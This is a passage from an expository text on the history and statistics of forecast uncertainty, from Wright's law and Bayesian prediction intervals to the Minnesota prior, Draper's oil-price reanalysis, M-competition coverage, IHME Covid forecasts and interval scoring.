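Many analysts link costs to experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing, costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran the same kind of hindcast on 51 technologies with both Wright's law and the random walk, and again needed autocorrelated shocks. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they assumed that the forecaster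 knew future production. Cumulative production usually grows so smoothly that it is almost interchangeable with time as a predictor, so costs that depend on one will appear to depend on the other.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared both kinds of model with expert judgment. The researchers made forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies and checked them against observed costs in 2019. The models' ranges captured the observed costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. Nearly all the forecasts, from both models and experts, underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues attribute this to structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A random walk with drift allows for large shocks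 but assumes that the drift stays constant.

The drift can also change simply because a total cost is the sum of parts that behave differently. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2025), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of solar and wind power into components. Since 1990, solar modules and the rest of a solar installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the rest of a wind installation has not become cheaper. They therefore expect the cost of solar power to keep falling, while the cost of wind power falls more slowly and approaches a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a random walk fitted to the total cost of wind power would not have.

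*The structure of technological learning* reports a similar problem for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Different defensible assumptions about how experience is shared between regions, machine types and cost components lead to materially different cost projections, even with the same assumed learning rate.

A technology's use eventually levels off, so constant drift is a poor long-run model for it. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, instead fitted S-shaped curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and tested the forecasts on data they had held back. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and when use had reached only 5% of its eventual level. But the bands are wide for a technology that is still growing. For solar power in 2050,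 the central estimate is about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, with a 90% prediction interval of 18 to 290 trillion.

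## Bayesian prediction and how a prior narrows the band, 1964 to 1986

A forecaster with one short record can use information from elsewhere, as Farmer and Lafond did when they pooled 53 technologies. Bayesian methods express such information as a prior, which can narrow the prediction band.

A narrower band does not guarantee a better forecast. Zellner (1963), in *Decision Rules for Economic Forecasting*, found that simple rules for combining prior information with data gave smaller mean squared errors than the usual techniques, provided that the prior information was "at least reasonably accurate".

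### Averaging over the possible trends

In 1964 the statistician John Aitchison approached prediction through *tolerance regions*, ranges that have a stated probability of containing at least a stated share of a population. For example, a range might have a 90% chance of containing at least 95% of a factory's light bulbs. According to *Bayesian tolerance regions, with an application to linear mixed models* (2022), Aitchison derived a Bayesian version from decision theory and contrasted it with the frequentist one. He later wrote a paper on ranges that contain a stated share of the population on average. Such a range is a prediction interval, because the average share equals the chance that one new observation falls inside.

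Zellner and Chetty worked out Bayesian predictions for regression models in 1965. John Aitchison and Ian Dunsmore published a textbook, *Statistical Prediction Analysis*, in 1975. According to a review excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of John Aitchison's books*, they regarded any inference that depends on envisaging a future event as a prediction problem. The book covers both frequentist and Bayesian methods. In a *Book Review* (1976) for the American Mathematical Society, the statistician Seymour Geisser called it the first textbook on "predictivism", which puts predicting observable outcomes ahead of estimating parameters.

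The central formula of the approach, set out in *Predictive Distributions in Statistics*, defines the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y | data) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

Here y is the future observation and θ stands for the model's unknowns, which for a straight line are its level, its slope and σ. The first factor is the distribution of y given θ, the second is the posterior distribution of θ, and the integral averages the first over the second. A computer can approximate the integral by drawing a line and a σ at random from the posterior, adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the line's value on the forecast date, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% prediction interval. Without the added noise, the same range is the 95% credible interval for the trend on that date. If no value of θ makes the model right, the formula averages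 only over wrong models.

The variance of the posterior predictive distribution splits into two parts:

variance of the new observation = expected noise variance + variance of the trend

The predictive variance is the sum of the trend's variance and the expected noise variance, because the new noise averages zero whatever the trend is. A prior can therefore narrow the band by reducing uncertainty about the trend, lowering the expected noise variance, or both.

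Bayesian methods narrow the band only if the prior contains information. Flat priors, spread evenly over all levels, all slopes and the logarithm of σ, give the regression band from the 1920s. For any given σ, the posterior for the trend is a normal distribution centred on the fitted line with variance σ²L, and adding the noise increases the variance to σ²(1 + L). Averaging over the possible values of σ turns the normal distribution into Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of observations. For the eight yearly values, the interval in year 13 is again 13.0 ± 2.06 doublings.

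### Two analysts with the same eight values

The effect of a prior is easiest to follow if the forecaster knows that σ is 0.5. The 95% multiplier is then 1.96 instead of 2.447, and the flat-prior forecast for year 13 is 13.0 ± 1.65.

The slope estimated from the eight values is 1.0, with a variance of σ²/Sxx, or 0.25/42. Its standard error is 0.077, so its 95% interval runs from 0.849 to 1.151. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by its variance, here 168. If the prior for the slope is a normal distribution too, the rule for updating it is short:

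- posterior precision = prior precision + data precision
- posterior mean = average of the prior mean and the data's estimate, weighted by their precisions

The rule follows from multiplying two bell curves. The exponent of each contains the squared distance from the curve's centre, divided by twice its variance. Multiplying the curves adds the exponents, and apart from a constant, the sum is another squared distance, centred on the weighted average and scaled by the combined precision.

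Suppose two analysts forecast year 13. One has studied similar products and expects a slope of 0.85 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The other has studied a different set of products and expects 1.15, with the same standard deviation. Both slopes lie inside the 95% interval from the data alone, so the eight values do not clearly contradict either.

| Prior for the slope | Slope after updating | Forecast for year 13 | 95% prediction interval | In original units |
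|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.00 | 13.0 | 11.35 to 14.65 | 2,600 to 25,800 |
| 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.87 | 11.9 | 10.75 to 13.03 | 1,700 to 8,400 |
| 1.15 ± 0.03 | 1.13 | 14.1 | 12.97 to 15.25 | 8,000 to 38,900 |

Each analyst's band is 31% narrower than the flat-prior band, and the two analysts' bands barely overlap. The flat-prior forecast of 13.0 is at the upper edge of one and the lower edge of the other. Someone who saw only one of these charts could not tell that an equally confident analyst's forecast differed by a factor of more than four.

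The analysts disagree because most of each forecast comes from the prior. The prior's standard deviation of 0.03 gives it a precision of 1,111, against 168 for the data, so it has 87% of the weight on the slope. Each analyst's prior is as precise as an estimate from about 15 yearly observations, though only eight are available. After 30 years of observations, the prior's weight would fall to 11%.

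The prior matters more at longer lead times. In year 9 it narrows the band by only 14%, because noise accounts for most of the variance. In year 30 it narrows the band by 56%, from ±3.99 to ±1.74. The two central forecasts for year 30 are 6.6 doublings apart, a factor of about 100.

The prior's weight also depends on the assumption about shocks. If the series is a random walk with drift, seven yearly changes give a much less precise estimate of the drift than eight points give of a fixed trend's slope. The same prior would then have 99% of the weight, and the data would need more than 800 yearly changes to have as much weight as the prior. The year 13 interval would still be about ±3.8 doublings because of future shocks.

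For this example, Zellner's condition that the prior information be reasonably accurate can be made exact. Let V be the variance of the data's estimate of the slope, τ the prior's standard deviation, and δ the distance between the prior's centre and the true slope. Averaged over the samples the forecaster might have drawn, combining the prior with the data gives a smaller squared error than the data alone only if

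δ² < V + 2τ²

With the eight values and τ = 0.03, a prior improves on the flat-prior forecast only if its centre is within 0.088 of the true slope. If the true slope is 1.0, both analysts' priors are centred 0.15 away from it. Their typical error in year 13 is then about 1.23 doublings, compared with 0.84 for the flat-prior forecast, and their 95% intervals would contain the outcome only 52% of the time. If the true slope is 0.85, the first analyst's forecasts are more accurate than the flat-prior ones and the narrower band is justified. Eight values are too few to tell which slope is correct.

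### The noise floor

A slope prior reduces only one part of the forecast variance. In year 13 the parts are:

| Source of variance | Flat prior | Slope prior with standard deviation 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Doubt about the level | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Doubt about the slope | 0.430 | 0.056 |
| Total | 0.711 | 0.338 |
| 95% half-width | 1.65 | 1.14 |

Making the slope prior ten times tighter, with a standard deviation of 0.003, would reduce the half-width only from 1.14 to 1.04. An analyst who also knew the exact level would still have a half-width of 0.98, which is 1.96 times σ. The prediction band approaches this same limit, the noise floor, as data accumulate, and a tighter prior on the trend cannot lower it.

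Only a prior on σ or on the distribution of the errors can lower the floor. Assuming that σ is known is such a prior, with all its weight on a single value, and it reduces the flat-prior half-width here by 20%, from 2.06 to 1.65, without any new observations. Eight values leave σ quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 1.10. An analyst might think σ is about 0.35 and give this belief the weight of an estimate with 20 degrees of freedom, as many as a line fitted to 22 other values would have. Combining this prior with the data gives an estimate of 0.39 for σ and a half-width of 1.35 in year 13, with no prior on the slope.

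The floor also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 were spread evenly over a fixed range, the 95% floor would be ±0.82. Tails heavier than the normal distribution's can raise the floor, but mostly at higher percentages. For a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the 95% floor remains ±0.98, while the 99% floor rises from ±1.29 to ±1.63. Eight observations contain almost no information about errors that occur one time in a hundred, so the 99% band depends almost entirely on the assumed shape.

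### A straight line as a prior on curvature

In Bayesian terms, a straight line is a quadratic with a prior that puts all its weight on zero curvature, though forecasters who fit one often think they are using no prior. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, made this argument about economic models in general. A forecaster who includes a variable and estimates its effect freely assumes that nothing is known about the coefficient, and one who leaves it out assumes that the coefficient "is known to be zero". Most forecasters' opinions lie in between. Estima, which publishes econometrics software, calls the Bayesian restrictions "fuzzy" and the alternative "hard".

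For the eight values, let the curvature be the coefficient on the squared distance from the middle of the period. The data put it at 0.041, with a standard error of 0.039, which is about one standard error from zero. Three treatments of this coefficient give three forecasts for year 13, with σ known and flat priors on the level and slope:

| Prior on curvature | Curvature after updating | Forecast | In original units |
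|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero (straight line) | 0 | 13.0 ± 1.65 | 2,600 to 25,800 |
| 0 ± 0.02 | 0.009 | 13.6 ± 2.9 | 1,700 to 89,000 |
| Flat (free quadratic) | 0.041 | 15.7 ± 5.3 | 1,400 to 2.2 million |

A curvature of 0.02 is a modest departure from a straight line. Growth would rise from 1.0 doubling a year in the middle of the period to 1.34 a year in year 13. Allowing for curvature of roughly that size, in either direction, makes the band about 1.7 times as wide as the straight line's. The two analysts both ruled out curvature by assuming a straight line. If the one who expects a slope of 0.85 adopted the 0 ± 0.02 prior on curvature, the forecast would change from 11.9 ± 1.14 to 12.5 ± 2.6. The band would then be wider than the straight line's under a flat prior, despite the tight prior on the slope. A little uncertainty about the trend's shape can therefore widen the band more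 than a tight prior on its slope narrows it, particularly at long lead times.

### The Minnesota prior

The best evidence for informative priors from this period comes from economic forecasting, where models had too many coefficients for the data. A *vector autoregression* forecasts several variables, predicting each from the recent values of all of them. Litterman's version had seven variables, including growth in real gross national product (GNP), inflation and unemployment, and used the last six quarters of each. Each equation therefore had 43 coefficients, including a constant. For the first forecasts in the test, in 1971, he had fewer than 90 quarterly observations.

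Over the past observations, L averages the number of coefficients divided by the number of observations. For the straight line through eight points, this is 2/8. For this model it is about a half, so estimating the coefficients adds about 50% to the noise variance even for periods already in the data, and more for new ones. A prior that holds most coefficients near sensible values removes much of that extra variance.

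Economists usually reduced the number of coefficients by dropping variables. Litterman compared this with the Bayesian method on 3,000 simulated data sets in which an outcome depended on six variables of declining importance. With 13 noisy observations, the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients was 0.62 for the Bayesian method, 0.90 for the best regression on a selection of variables, and 4.23 for a regression on all six. With 31 observations and very little noise, the full regression was only 4% worse than the Bayesian method. When the variance of the prior was four times too large, the Bayesian error in the 13-observation case rose to 0.81, still lower than that of any regression.

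Litterman acknowledged that the test favoured the Bayesian method because he drew the true coefficients from the prior. The robustness check is also limited, because the mistaken prior was too loose but had the right centre. The two analysts' priors may have the wrong centre and be too tight, which does far more damage.

#### What it shrinks, and towards what

Litterman worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and forecasters came to call his prior the Minnesota prior. Its starting point is that each economic variable behaves roughly like a random walk with drift, the model of the previous section. This gives each coefficient a centre and a standard deviation:

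- A variable's own value one quarter ago has a coefficient centred on one, with a standard deviation λ, the *tightness* of the prior. Litterman's best results came with λ = 0.2.
- Its own values from further back have coefficients centred on zero, with a standard deviation of λ divided by the number of quarters. For two quarters ago it is 0.1, and for six quarters ago 0.03.
- The other variables have coefficients centred on zero, with standard deviations only a fifth as large, after an adjustment for differences in units.
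- The constant, which sets the drift, has a flat prior.

The prior is therefore strongly informative about the many small coefficients but uninformative about the long-run growth rate, the opposite of the two analysts' priors. It narrows the band by limiting how much coincidences in the data can affect the model's estimates. Litterman considered the flat prior on the constant and the random-walk centre the prior's most objectionable features, and suggested that a centre below one might suit a variable such as GNP growth. Current versions allow for this. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) sets the centre at one for persistent series and at zero for series that return to an average.

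#### The record against rival forecasts

Litterman compared forecasts for 1971 to 1975 with and without the prior, making each one from only the data available beforehand. He divided their typical error by that of a forecast of no change, so a ratio below one means the model did better. Averaged over one to eight quarters ahead, the prior reduced the ratio from 1.20 to 0.70 for GNP growth, from 1.62 to 0.76 for unemployment and from 1.14 to 0.92 for inflation. It also improved investment forecasts, but their ratio was still 1.13. Since he had chosen the prior's tightness on the same data, he ran a second test on 1976 to 1979. The model's inflation errors were clearly smaller than those of two commercial forecasters, Data Resources (DRI) and Chase Econometrics, although DRI was better on unemployment.

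In *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, Doan, Litterman and Sims also found that such a prior gave better forecasts of ten macroeconomic variables than forecasting each variable from its own past alone. The prior reduced the effects of the variables on one another, but considerable interaction remained.

A harder test began in May 1980, when Litterman began issuing monthly forecasts from a six-variable model without adjusting them by judgment. He first forecast that unemployment would rise from 6.1% to above 11% by the end of 1982. The forecasting firms DRI, Chase and Wharton predicted peaks between 7.5% and 8.2%. Unemployment reached 10.8%. The next table compares the root mean squared errors of his forecasts over five years with those of the most accurate rival for each variable. The errors are in percentage points for unemployment and in percent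 of the level for the other variables.

| Variable | Litterman, 4 quarters ahead | Best rival, 4 quarters ahead | Litterman, 8 quarters ahead | Best rival, 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 1.83 | 2.47 | 2.96 | 3.48 |
| Price level | 2.97 | 1.33 | 8.03 | 4.21 |
| Nominal GNP | 3.57 | 3.13 | 6.47 | 6.34 |
| Unemployment | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.70 | 1.67 |

A model that took about three minutes to run on a personal computer thus matched services that sold their forecasts for thousands of dollars a year. It was better on output, about as good on unemployment, and much worse on prices, which it had forecast so well before 1980. Litterman stressed that the sample was small and that the errors at long lead times were highly correlated. He reported that his model was the most accurate of the four in 34.8% of 1,604 forecasts, against 27.3% for DRI, the next best. This is weaker evidence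 than it seems, because the three firms' forecasts tended to be close together, and a forecaster who stands apart from a group is often nearest to the outcome without being more accurate on average.

Litterman also estimated how large the model's errors should be by simulating 100 artificial histories from it and forecasting each one. For real GNP eight quarters ahead, the simulated error averaged 3.59 and the actual error was slightly smaller, at 2.96. For the price level, the simulated error averaged 4.26 and the actual error was 8.03, about two and a half standard errors higher. A prediction band computed from the model would have been roughly right for output and far too narrow for prices. The Minnesota prior had reduced the uncertainty from estimating too many coefficients, but the model still could not predict the fall in inflation in the early 1980s. Litterman later added the value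 of the dollar and stock prices, which cut the one-year-ahead inflation error by 32% in a retrospective test. He did not count this towards the record because he had chosen the variables after the fact.

### Letting the data choose the prior's strength

Litterman chose the tightness by trying four values from 0.1 to 0.5, and found that the forecasts were not very sensitive to the choice. Researchers later turned to the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under a model and its prior, before the model is fitted to them. It is low if the prior is too tight and the data fall far from its centre, or if the prior is so loose that its probability is spread thinly over many possible data sets. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri popularized this approach in a 2015 paper. They treated the tightness as one more unknown and, as González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2025) describe in *Misspecification-Robust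 Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, averaged the forecasts over its possible values instead of fixing it.

The two analysts can apply the same idea to their slope priors. The distance between each prior's centre and the estimated slope is 0.15. Sampling error, at 0.077, explains part of it, and the marginal likelihood is highest when the prior's standard deviation accounts for the rest:

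√(0.15² − 0.077²) ≈ 0.13

This is more than four times as loose as the analysts' 0.03. The prior's weight falls from 87% to 26%, and the forecasts for year 13 become 12.7 ± 1.5 and 13.3 ± 1.5, which mostly overlap. The prior now narrows the band by only 8%, down from 31%. But the eight values support the looser prior over the tighter one by a factor of only 1.7, so an analyst with good reasons for 0.03 could reasonably keep it.

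The marginal likelihood gives more information about how tight the prior should be in a vector autoregression, where a single tightness governs dozens of coefficients in each equation. The forecaster can infer the tightness from how far those coefficients typically lie from the prior's centre. Even there, the estimate is often imprecise. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) selected the tightness this way for three economic models. In two of them, doubling it from 0.15 to 0.3 changed the marginal likelihood by less than a factor of ten, once the weight on the other variables was adjusted to match.

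Choosing a prior by marginal likelihood also assumes that the rest of the model is right. González-Casasús and Schorfheide compared marginal likelihood with a criterion that directly estimates forecast error at the chosen lead time. In simulations, their criterion did only slightly worse when the model was correct and led to substantially smaller forecast errors when it was wrong. A forecaster who uses the data to set the strength of the prior therefore still depends on the model's form, and cannot use marginal likelihood to detect an error that every candidate shares.

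Bayesian vector autoregressions remain a standard benchmark forty years later, but newer methods have outperformed them in recent tests. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, trained a small neural network on about ten million artificial time series, then tuned it on simulated economic data, some of it generated by Bayesian vector autoregressions. The network outperformed those models in a test that used only the figures available at each date. Its training works much like a prior, because the network learns what time series usually look like before it is given the one to forecast. Carriero and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison in which Chronos-2, a much larger pretrained network, beat Bayesian vector autoregressions on average. Its advantage was largest in crises, when past relationships between the variables broke down.

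## Forecast bands that missed, 1980 to 2020

Around the time Litterman's model missed the fall in inflation, a well-known set of oil price forecasts also failed. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They ran 10 leading econometric models under 12 scenarios with different assumptions about supply, demand and growth. They described one, the "reference" scenario, as a plausible median case.

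Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, reexamined these oil price forecasts. Under the reference scenario, the ten models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied 90% limits of about $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. The group had warned readers not to treat the reference scenario as its forecast, but it had also concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise, not whether they would. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion worldwide in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

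The band from $27 to $51 measured only how far ten models disagreed about the expected price under one set of assumptions. It left out the other 11 scenarios. It also left out the scatter of actual prices around any one model's forecast, which the group had not tried to estimate.

### A wider band for the oil price

Draper calculated the band that the group could have published in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%, depending on how many unusual conditions had to hold at once. He weighted the ten models equally. For the scatter around each model's forecast he had no data, so he tried several values and reported results for a standard deviation of 25% of the forecast. He then simulated 100,000 prices from the mixture. The variance of the result has three parts:

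| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | 354 | 40% |
| Differences between models, given the scenario | 363 | 41% |
| Scatter around the forecast, given both | 178 | 20% |
| Total | 895 | 100% |

The original band included only the differences between models. Chatfield points out that analysts normally count only the scatter around their chosen model's forecast, which here is a fifth of the total.

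The new distribution has a mean of about $46 and a standard deviation of about $30. Its 90% interval, $20 to $92, also missed the actual price of $13, which is slightly below even the distribution's 1% point of $14. Draper claims only that $13 was unlikely but no longer out of the question under the new distribution, and that decision makers who had seen that distribution would have hedged more.

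The extra scenarios widened the band mostly in the wrong direction, towards the surprises that the experts had imagined. The upper limit rose by $41 and the lower limit fell by only $7. Two scenarios with a sudden cut in OPEC's production capacity, with a combined probability of 8%, contribute more than three quarters of the variance between scenarios. Draper notes that one of the neglected scenarios somewhat resembled what happened, but even in the lowest scenario the models' average for 1986 was $29, more than twice the actual price.

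### Why data cannot settle the structure

The oil calculation is an example of a general rule for combining models:

variance of the forecast = average variance within the models + variance of the central forecasts between the models

A forecaster who picks the best-fitting model and treats it as correct sets the second term, the variance between models, to zero and keeps only that model's share of the first, the variance within models. Both terms matter. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to a fixed trend and a random walk for the eight yearly values. Their central forecasts for year 13 are 13.0 and 13.4 doublings, so the variance between them is only about 0.05. The variances within the models are 0.7 and 6.3, which average 3.5. A band based only on the spread of central forecasts, like the one for oil, would be very narrow here because the two central forecasts are close.

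With enough data, the choice of prior for a parameter such as a slope matters little, and the two analysts' priors would have had little weight left after 30 years. Draper argues that the choice of model form still matters however much data there is, and he explains why with a simple example, a string of yes-or-no outcomes.

A complete model of yes-or-no outcomes assigns a probability to every possible string of them. Ten outcomes can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, strings, and because their probabilities must sum to one, the model has 1,023 numbers to specify. The usual assumption, that the outcomes are independent and all have the same chance of a yes, leaves only one. Ten observations cannot test that assumption in any detail, and collecting more does not help, because each new outcome doubles the number of possible strings but adds only one observation. Draper concludes that "we cannot count on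 'the data to swamp the prior'" when the structure is in doubt.

A prior spread evenly over all model structures is useless, and one that puts all its weight on a single structure usually makes the bands too narrow. Draper recommends starting with one model and adding alternatives that are plausible given the data and would change the forecast substantially. An alternative with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however strong the evidence for it becomes. For example, a straight-line model gives all curvature a probability of zero, so updating it on new data can never raise the probability that growth is speeding up.

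Uncertainty bands have also missed for the speed of light, which does not change. Draper cites work showing that about every 20 years, physicists accepted a new value that was inconsistent with the uncertainty band around the old one. The bands accounted for random error in the readings but not for each experiment's bias, which repeated readings with the same equipment cannot reduce. Adding a term for that bias makes the bands wider and better calibrated.

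### Coverage across thousands of series

A single miss is weak evidence about calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated 90% band misses one time in ten. The M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has run since the early 1980s, provide better evidence. Entrants forecast many real business, economic and demographic series, and the organizers compare the forecasts with withheld values.

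*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) is about prediction intervals, despite its title, and uses the 1,001 series from the original competition. In the data used to fit the models, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the stated level. In the forecasts, it was much higher for the great majority of series, lead times and methods.

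In 2002, Rob Hyndman and colleagues measured how far prediction intervals fell short of their stated coverage for *exponential smoothing*, a family of methods that forecast from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones. Many companies used these methods without a probability model. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues had matched each method to a model in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2000), which made it possible to calculate prediction intervals. According to Hyndman's later post on R-bloggers, 95% intervals from these models contained only 71% to 87% of the withheld outcomes.

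The outcomes fell outside the intervals roughly three to six times as often as they should have. If the errors were normal and centred on the forecast, intervals with 87% coverage would have needed to be 1.3 times as wide to reach their stated coverage, and those with 71% coverage almost 1.9 times as wide.

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, repeated the exercise on data from the first and third competitions and added ARIMA models. The 95% intervals never covered more than 95% of outcomes and sometimes covered as few as 76.8%. The ARIMA models did particularly poorly.

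### Why the intervals are too narrow

Chatfield lists five possible reasons, and not all of them apply to every forecast:

- The errors may not follow a normal distribution, or outliers and recording mistakes may distort the estimate of their size.
- A forecast that depends on other variables, such as ice cream sales on temperature, requires forecasts of those variables too.
- The forecaster may have chosen the wrong model.
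- The model's parameters are only estimates.
- The process may change, either during the period covered by the data or afterwards.

Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the past process will continue. He says time-series intervals generally account only for random error. Simulation could cover the parameter estimates and the choice of model, but when he wrote in 2014 almost nobody used it because it took too long to run.

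Two functions in Hyndman's forecasting package for R, a statistical programming language, fit a random walk with drift, but only one includes uncertainty about the drift in its prediction intervals.

Statisticians have worked hard on parameter uncertainty, the easiest of these problems to treat mathematically. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, quote an earlier version of Chatfield's list but address only parameter estimation. They assume normal errors and leave the remaining problems for later research, arguing that forecasters need reliable intervals in the basic case first. But Chatfield thinks parameter uncertainty matters less than the other problems except in short series, and Makridakis and colleagues think uncertainty about the model is probably the biggest factor.

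Choosing a model by how well it fits past data hides this doubt. The chosen model fits well partly because it matches accidents in the data, so its errors look smaller than they will be in future. Chatfield describes neural networks that he and a colleague fitted to a standard series of airline passenger numbers. The standard deviation of the networks' one-step-ahead forecast errors was typically about twice that of their errors on the data used to fit them. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, which fitted the past better but forecast worse.

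Draper gives an extreme example from regression, a simulation by another researcher in which the outcome had no connection with the variables used to explain it. The average p-value should therefore have been 0.5, but every strategy that used standard procedures to select variables gave an average below 0.01, and the most opportunistic gave one well below 0.001. An analyst who trusted the result would have seen a strong relationship in pure noise, and a band calculated from it would have been too narrow.

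### The shape of the errors

Makridakis and colleagues also blame the assumption of normal errors, especially when the true distribution has fat tails, so that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. As with the noise floor for the eight yearly values, this matters mostly at high percentages. The next table compares the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails. Both have the same standard deviation, σ.

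| Level | Normal limit | Student-t limit | Share of Student-t errors within the normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±0.67σ | ±0.44σ | 67% |
| 95% | ±1.96σ | ±1.84σ | 95.7% |
| 99% | ±2.58σ | ±3.37σ | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | ±3.29σ | ±7.46σ | 98.9% |

At 95%, the fat-tailed distribution needs a slightly narrower band than the normal one because a few very large errors account for much of its variance, and most of its errors are smaller than the normal distribution would imply. If a forecaster knows σ, fat tails alone cannot explain why 95% intervals covered only 71% to 87% of outcomes. Fat tails can contribute when σ has to be estimated, because a short record without large errors gives too low an estimate.

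If errors follow this t-distribution, a normal 99% band misses about 2% of outcomes instead of 1%. An error larger than four standard deviations occurs about once in 160 observations under the t-distribution and about once in 16,000 under the normal distribution.

Few records are long enough to show which distribution is right. Errors beyond 2.58σ have a probability of 1% under the normal distribution and 2.1% under the t-distribution. The probability that a record of 50 observations contains no such error is 60% under the normal distribution and 35% under the t-distribution, so their absence is only weak evidence for normal errors.

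Chatfield reports that the economist Clive Granger suggested stating 50% intervals instead of 95% ones, because they are less sensitive to outliers and to departures from the model's assumptions. Chatfield thought it undesirable to give an interval with only an even chance of containing the outcome. The suggestion also fails for the t-distribution in the table, where a 50% interval based on a normal distribution would contain 67% of outcomes.

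Very large data sets make it possible to see the tails of the error distribution. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, examined about 630,000 errors from yearly series and two million from quarterly ones. The normal distribution fitted the errors well within two standard deviations, but their tails were fatter than normal, as one would expect from economic data with occasional sudden breaks.

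### Daily deaths from Covid-19

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of daily deaths for each US state, with 95% intervals. US officials and the media followed them closely. The institute's first model fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths, which assumed that deaths would fall about as quickly as they had risen.

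In *Learning as We Go* (2020), Roman Marchant and colleagues compared deaths in each state with the intervals that IHME had published beforehand. Next-day deaths fell outside the first model's 95% interval as much as 70% of the time, and the forecasts did not improve as the lead time shortened. Because an epidemic has little time to change in a day, so many misses suggest that the intervals understated even the ordinary scatter of daily counts.

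IHME then revised the model several times. More states' figures fell inside the later intervals, but Marchant and colleagues attributed this to the intervals being wider. The central forecasts had not become more accurate, and there was some evidence that they had become less accurate. The researchers doubted that such wide intervals were useful for setting policy and allocating resources.

### Judging a narrow band

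The two versions of the IHME model failed in opposite ways, so coverage alone is not enough to judge a band. A forecaster can always reach 95% coverage by making the band wide enough. Evaluators usually check calibration first and then prefer the narrowest of the calibrated bands.

Checking calibration takes many outcomes. A band that covers 80% of outcomes in the long run still has an 11% chance of containing all of the first ten. The outcomes also need to be reasonably independent. Ten oil price forecasts for the same year are effectively one test, because a collapse in the price makes them all wrong.

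In 1972 the statistician Robert Winkler proposed the *interval score*, which combines calibration and width. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For an interval that should miss a share α of outcomes, the penalty is 2/α times the distance by which it missed. The multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% interval.

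Forecasts of the 1986 oil price can be scored by adding an interval's width in dollars to 20 times the distance by which it missed the actual price of $13. Lower scores are better. The interval from $27 to $51 is $24 wide and missed by $14, so it scores 24 + 20 × 14 = 304. Draper's interval from $20 to $92 is $72 wide and missed by $7, so it scores 72 + 20 × 7 = 212, which is better even though the interval is three times as wide. An interval from $10 to $100 would have contained the price and scored 90.

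On average, the score is best for a forecaster who states the interval they actually believe in. For normal errors with a known σ and a 95% target, the average scores are:

| Half-width of the interval | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0σ | 68% | 8.7σ |
| 1.5σ | 87% | 5.3σ |
| 1.96σ | 95% | 4.7σ |
| 3.0σ | 99.7% | 6.0σ |

An interval that is 50% too narrow scores much worse than one that is 50% too wide, because the penalty for a miss is steep. A narrower band can still score better, but only if the forecaster has reduced the forecast errors. If better information halved σ, the standard deviation of those errors, the correct interval would have half the width and half the score, where lower is better.

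### How the best M4 methods set their widths

The fourth M competition, M4, ran in the first half of 2018 and was the first in the series to ask for intervals. According to the organizers' page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, the contest used 100,000 series and judged the 95% intervals by a scaled interval score and by how close their coverage came to 95%. The two entries with the most accurate forecasts also had coverage close to 95%. An article in INSEAD Knowledge called this "an amazing success" and said its authors knew of no earlier methods that had managed it.

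These entries did not take their widths from a formula that assumes one model is right. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a method that combines exponential smoothing with a neural network, described in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020). In an earlier conference talk, Smyl (2017) explained how to train such a network to produce the limits of an interval directly, by minimizing the *pinball loss*.

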